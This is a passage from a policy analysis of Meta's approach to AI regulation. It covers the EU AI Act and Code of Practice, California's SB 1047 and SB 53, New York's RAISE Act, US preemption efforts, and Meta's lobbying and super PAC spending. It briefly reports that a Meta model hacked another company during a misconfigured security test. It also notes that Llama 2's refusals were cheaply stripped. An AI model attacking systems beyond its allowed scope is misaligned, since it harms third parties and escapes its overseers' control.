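
Kaplan's best argument about legal uncertainty is that a company could sign the Code, carry out every measure and still face a fine, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. However, a company that does not sign has even less guidance, since the Act requires only that it "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and leaves the method to the Code. LeCun and the other executives had requested a similar arrangement in 2023, with broad principles in the law and the details elsewhere.

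### What the other companies did

Meta was the only leading Western developer to reject the whole Code. Within days of its publication, Mistral and OpenAI announced that they would sign. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that OpenAI regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the rules. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also signed, although Google complained that parts of the Code departed from European copyright law and might expose trade secrets.

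Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta could also have signed only part of the Code, but it refused even the transparency chapter, which adds least to the law. This suggests that Meta objected to European AI regulation in general as much as to particular clauses.

The Commission answered that signing the Code was voluntary but complying with the Act was mandatory. Companies that did not sign would have to demonstrate compliance in another way, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported. In its guidance, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

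This makes Kaplan's complaint stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. By December 2026, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, was describing the choice as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If regulators judge every provider by the Code, a company can't entirely avoid it by declining to sign.

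*Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers an image model called Muse Image, gives one example of how Meta complies without having signed the Code. Meta filled in the Commission's official form and answered "No" when asked whether it had signed. When asked what it did before training to respect copyright opt-outs, Meta replied that its policy is to provide information about its web crawlers on its developer site, and linked to the page. The answer does not specify which opt-outs Meta had honoured.

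Signatories have not set a high standard either. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin assessed such summaries from across the industry in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of them a C for transparency and found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three large companies that had signed the Code but failed to publish meaningful summaries. On this duty, at least, signing seems to have made little difference to what the public learns.

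### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that the Act's duties applied to new models, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines matter more for open-weight models, because restricting availability has little effect when nobody can recall the released weights.

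The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so its maximum fine is about $6 billion. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, so the maximum will rise if Meta's revenue keeps growing.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers every Llama model through the first Llama 4 releases. The Muse models came later and have no grace period.

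The AI Office used its powers for the first time on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described two sets of requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. More than 30 companies were asked about copyright because they had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal enquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it was one of them.

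There was some reason to expect Meta to be among the recipients, because the requests followed a series of hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Borak (2026) noted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. But when Virkkunen discussed the security requests in October, the companies named as recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both had signed the Code. So far, signing has not kept companies from being questioned, and there is no public sign that Meta's refusal has brought it closer attention.

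The Commission has not announced any proceedings against Meta under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Meta has not reversed its refusal. The main order against Meta over AI in Europe came under competition law. Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commission told Meta to let rival chatbots use WhatsApp for free while an investigation continued.

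Meta may still face enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it may be working through a queue. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

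### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The Commission rejected the "stop the clock" letter in July 2025, then proposed a partial delay that November. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, most of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

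The businesses Kaplan cited had asked for a two-year delay that would also cover general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave them much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none for the models. Kaplan's objections were all about the duties of model developers, so he gained very little. Meta must still have a copyright policy, publish training summaries and, for its most powerful models, assess and reduce systemic risks.

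One enforcement arrangement does suit Meta. The AI Office, rather than 27 sets of national authorities, enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems that run on their provider's own model or are part of a very large online platform. Meta AI meets both conditions because it runs on Meta's models inside Facebook and Instagram. Meta and its allies had complained in the 2024 letter about inconsistent decisions across Europe, and on these rules Meta now deals mainly with a single regulator in Brussels.

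## Lobbying and election spending in the United States

In 2024 the United States had no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and state legislatures were starting to write their own AI laws. Meta opposed the strictest state bills, backed federal efforts to override state AI laws, and from 2025 put tens of millions of dollars into state elections.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. It barred them from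 releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or an altered copy, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

No Llama model was large enough to qualify. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that the largest, released that July, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. But Meta's next generation could easily have exceeded it.

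The words "or an altered copy" were the problem for Meta. Someone who retrained a covered model would have become its new developer only after spending at least $10 million and using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that, the original developer would have remained responsible, and removing the safeguards from Llama 2 had cost less than $200. If a stranger had stripped the refusals from a covered model published by Meta, and a criminal had used the result to black out a city, California's attorney general could have sued Meta. A court would then have asked whether the company took reasonable care and whether its model materially helped the attacker. The developer of a closed model would have faced the same questions, but it can watch for suspicious users and cut them off.

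In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. It was Meta's first public attack on a state's attempt to regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and that it required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta also argued developers would stop publishing models for fear of being held responsible for everything other people did with them.

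The point about benchmarks was fair, since governments and companies were still working out how to test for these dangers. But Meta could hardly keep the commitments it had made in Seoul a month earlier without such tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) similarly observed that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers across the industry already claimed to follow. The bill added a power for the attorney general to take developers to court.

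Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", and he amended it several times. Nathan Calvin described the last round in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They would face penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and would be liable for harm from an altered model only if the original had materially enabled it.

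These changes helped Meta, but the $10 million floor for retraining, which Wiener made permanent in the same round, mostly helped others. It assured people who adapted open models for less than that amount that they would have no duties, while the company that published the weights still had to consider what cheap alterations could do. The bill also excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a limited version of the marginal-risk test Meta had recommended to NTIA. By August, Wiener had met much of the open-source objection, but he could not meet its central part without exempting open models from the most important rule.

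Opposition to the bill continued. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, raised its effect on open models in a letter published by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024). The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had founded, said its concerns from May remained and that the bill would chill open-source development. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted to The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models did overtake American ones although the bill did not become law, so the prediction is poor evidence that regulation would have been the cause.

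Both houses passed SB 1047 by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September for reasons quite different from Meta's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on model size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He never mentioned open source, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating such risks. Meta got the outcome it wanted, but a bill written to satisfy Newsom's first objection could have covered more open models than SB 1047.

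### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025 and revised it to follow the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. That bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was.

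| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in annual revenue | $100 million in training costs |
| Published safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |
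| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed after major changes, December 2025 |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This is consistent with Meta's opposition to SB 1047, because SB 53 leaves out the rule that most threatened open weights, which would have held developers responsible for what others do with altered copies of their models. SB 53 also required little new work from Meta, which had already published a safety framework in February.

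Meta said less about the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like this one. The AI Alliance made the argument about open models. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the group said the bill would curb open-source development because developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products. Sherman had made nearly the same argument the previous year.

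Other industry groups made broader versions of this argument. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both of Wiener's bills, including the one Meta praised. In New York, NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, arguing that it punished developers for the acts of criminals, and called for a national approach instead. The most visible campaign came from the American Innovators Network. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the group, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

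In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with wording taken almost verbatim from California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies. He may be right, but Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that her changes went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had sought. After negotiating with the sponsors, Hochul signed a version that drops the ban on releasing a dangerous model and follows SB 53 in most respects, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days.

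### The AI Action Plan and the push for preemption

In February 2025, the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that most of Meta's submission defended open models. In the submission, which did not include the word "safety", Meta said open models were essential to beating China and warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard.

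PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarised Meta's other requests in the submission. Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, and it wanted Washington to recognise that a patchwork of state rules would raise costs and slow innovation. It also asked for an executive order from the president declaring that training AI on publicly available data is fair use, the exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

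The Plan, published in July 2025, gave Meta much of what it wanted on open models. It encouraged their development and use, and let developers choose between open and closed releases. It also told agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules, so that money would not go to states with burdensome ones. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta paid for, Joel Kaplan called the Plan "quite impressive" at removing obstacles to investment. The result can't be credited to Meta alone, however. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported that companies and universities made the same case for open source. The AI Alliance had also asked the government to favour open models in its own work.

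The Plan did not adopt the request on copyright. An executive order could have done little for Meta, because courts decide what counts as fair use, and Meta was already winning in court. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress for a national AI law, the White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted material was lawful, but it left the question to the courts.

Federal preemption of state AI laws proved harder to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged the Senate to agree. A compromise with a shorter moratorium collapsed on 30 June, largely because Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. The next day the Senate voted 99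 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since some supporters, including Ted Cruz, who had championed the measure, voted to remove it once it was clear they would lose.

Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to get a moratorium into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order creating a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. In the order he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and called for a federal bill to override those laws. The order could not repeal a state law, since that takes Congress or a court. David Dayen, writing in The American Prospect that month, suggested that Hochul's retreat might make such efforts obsolete, because companies could get weak laws directly from the states.

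Dayen's observation seems right about frontier models. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act, as signed, takes effect in January 2027. A company of Meta's size can tolerate both laws. Preempting state laws on other subjects, such as chatbots and children, would be worth more to Meta. Preemption also became harder to win after Democrats won the November 2026 elections, because it was mainly Republicans who had pushed for it. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, which lists at length what Meta wants from Washington, does not mention state AI laws.

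### The chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed this. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, engineering and public policy staff had all approved the rules. The public policy division was also asking governments to place fewer restrictions on Meta.

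Josh Hawley, who had written to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak two years earlier, opened an investigation the next day. 44 attorneys general also warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. That November, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws, partly because of how chatbots interacted with children.

The revelations did not defeat preemption. The Senate had rejected the moratorium six weeks earlier, Hawley and Blackburn already opposed it, and the administration still went ahead with its order in December. The revelations may have influenced the order's terms, which said that the proposed federal law should leave state child-safety laws alone. After August, supporters of preemption had a strong reason to make that concession, but Blackburn had raised the same issue in June, so they might have made it anyway.

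### What Meta asked of Washington in 2026

In July 2026 Meta signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI, alongside Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Wilson, 2026, *Meta pushes for looser AI rules as it launches smaller, customizable model*). Microsoft (2026) argued in a statement that US leadership in AI depends on "a strong, open ecosystem" and not on one frontier model. Meta now had allies with a commercial interest in open models, because Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out the servers. Zuckerberg's essay of 10 August made more specific requests.

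The most original proposal concerned testing before release. Zuckerberg suggested that leading developers give the government checkpoints of new models, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems while training continued, without delaying the public release. Meta argued that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, though Zuckerberg accepted that a longer delay might be worthwhile when that lead was large.

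He was arguing against a framework that already existed. An executive order of June 2026 had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Meta had warned in 2025 against using export controls on open models, and the Anthropic case showed that the government was willing to use them on a model after its release.

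The proposal has merit for defence, because thirty days is not long to fix a power grid's software and a checkpoint might give officials months. It is much weaker as a check on the developer. An unfinished model may lack abilities that it gains late in training, so testing a checkpoint can't replace testing the final version. The plan also sets aside no time for officials to object. This may be tolerable for a closed model, which a company can withdraw and later restore, as Anthropic's case shows. But a government can stop an open release only beforehand, and Meta's plan would remove the pause in which it could do so. The essay's call for less waiting was also awkwardly timed, as Meta had recently confirmed that one of its own models hacked another company during a misconfigured security test.

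Zuckerberg's second request was to ease restrictions on distillation and training data. He complained that American developers face limits on data that foreign ones do not, and argued for the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) contrasted this with the Trump administration's promise to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. A developer may freely distil its own model, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer. The dispute is over distilling a rival's model, from which a company behind the leaders has more to gain than the leaders do. Meta has not always followed Zuckerberg's principle. The licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model, a rule Meta relaxed in 2024.

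The other two requests were to keep export controls on advanced chips and to leave Americans free to use foreign open models. Zuckerberg thought that banning Chinese models would only give people worse AI, and that it was better to make American models good enough to beat them. This is a principled position, since a ban would have removed much of the competition for Meta's own models.

### Lobbying money and super PACs

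Meta spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company.

Meta's lobbying reports do not show how much of this spending concerned AI. Companies must file quarterly reports that list the subjects and bills they lobbied on and give a single spending total. They do not have to divide the total by subject or state which side they took. Meta's total also covers children's safety, privacy, competition and tax, and in 2025 the company was defending itself in a federal antitrust trial that could have forced it to give up Instagram and WhatsApp. The reports therefore show that Meta's lobbying grew during the years when it campaigned for open models, but not that the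 campaign caused the growth.

Meta also spends on elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. It founded the first, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, in August 2025, while the state's legislature was still debating SB 53, and gave it $20 million. The American Technology Excellence Project followed in September, with $45 million for races in other states. The New York Times reported that Meta had added two more by February 2026: Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans and started in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats and started in Illinois.

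The combined budget of $65 million for state elections was about two and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The timing suggests that Meta needed allies in the state legislatures because the Senate had just refused to stop the states from regulating AI. Republicans control Texas and Democrats control Illinois, and Meta supported the party in power in each state. Leading the Future, a separate super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a different approach and made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress.

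Election results are a poor measure of what Meta's money achieved, because Meta wants winning candidates' votes on later bills. It is also unclear whether those bills would concern open weights. The American Technology Excellence Project announced that it would also promote parents' control over how children use apps and AI, a subject on which Meta has disputes with state legislators.
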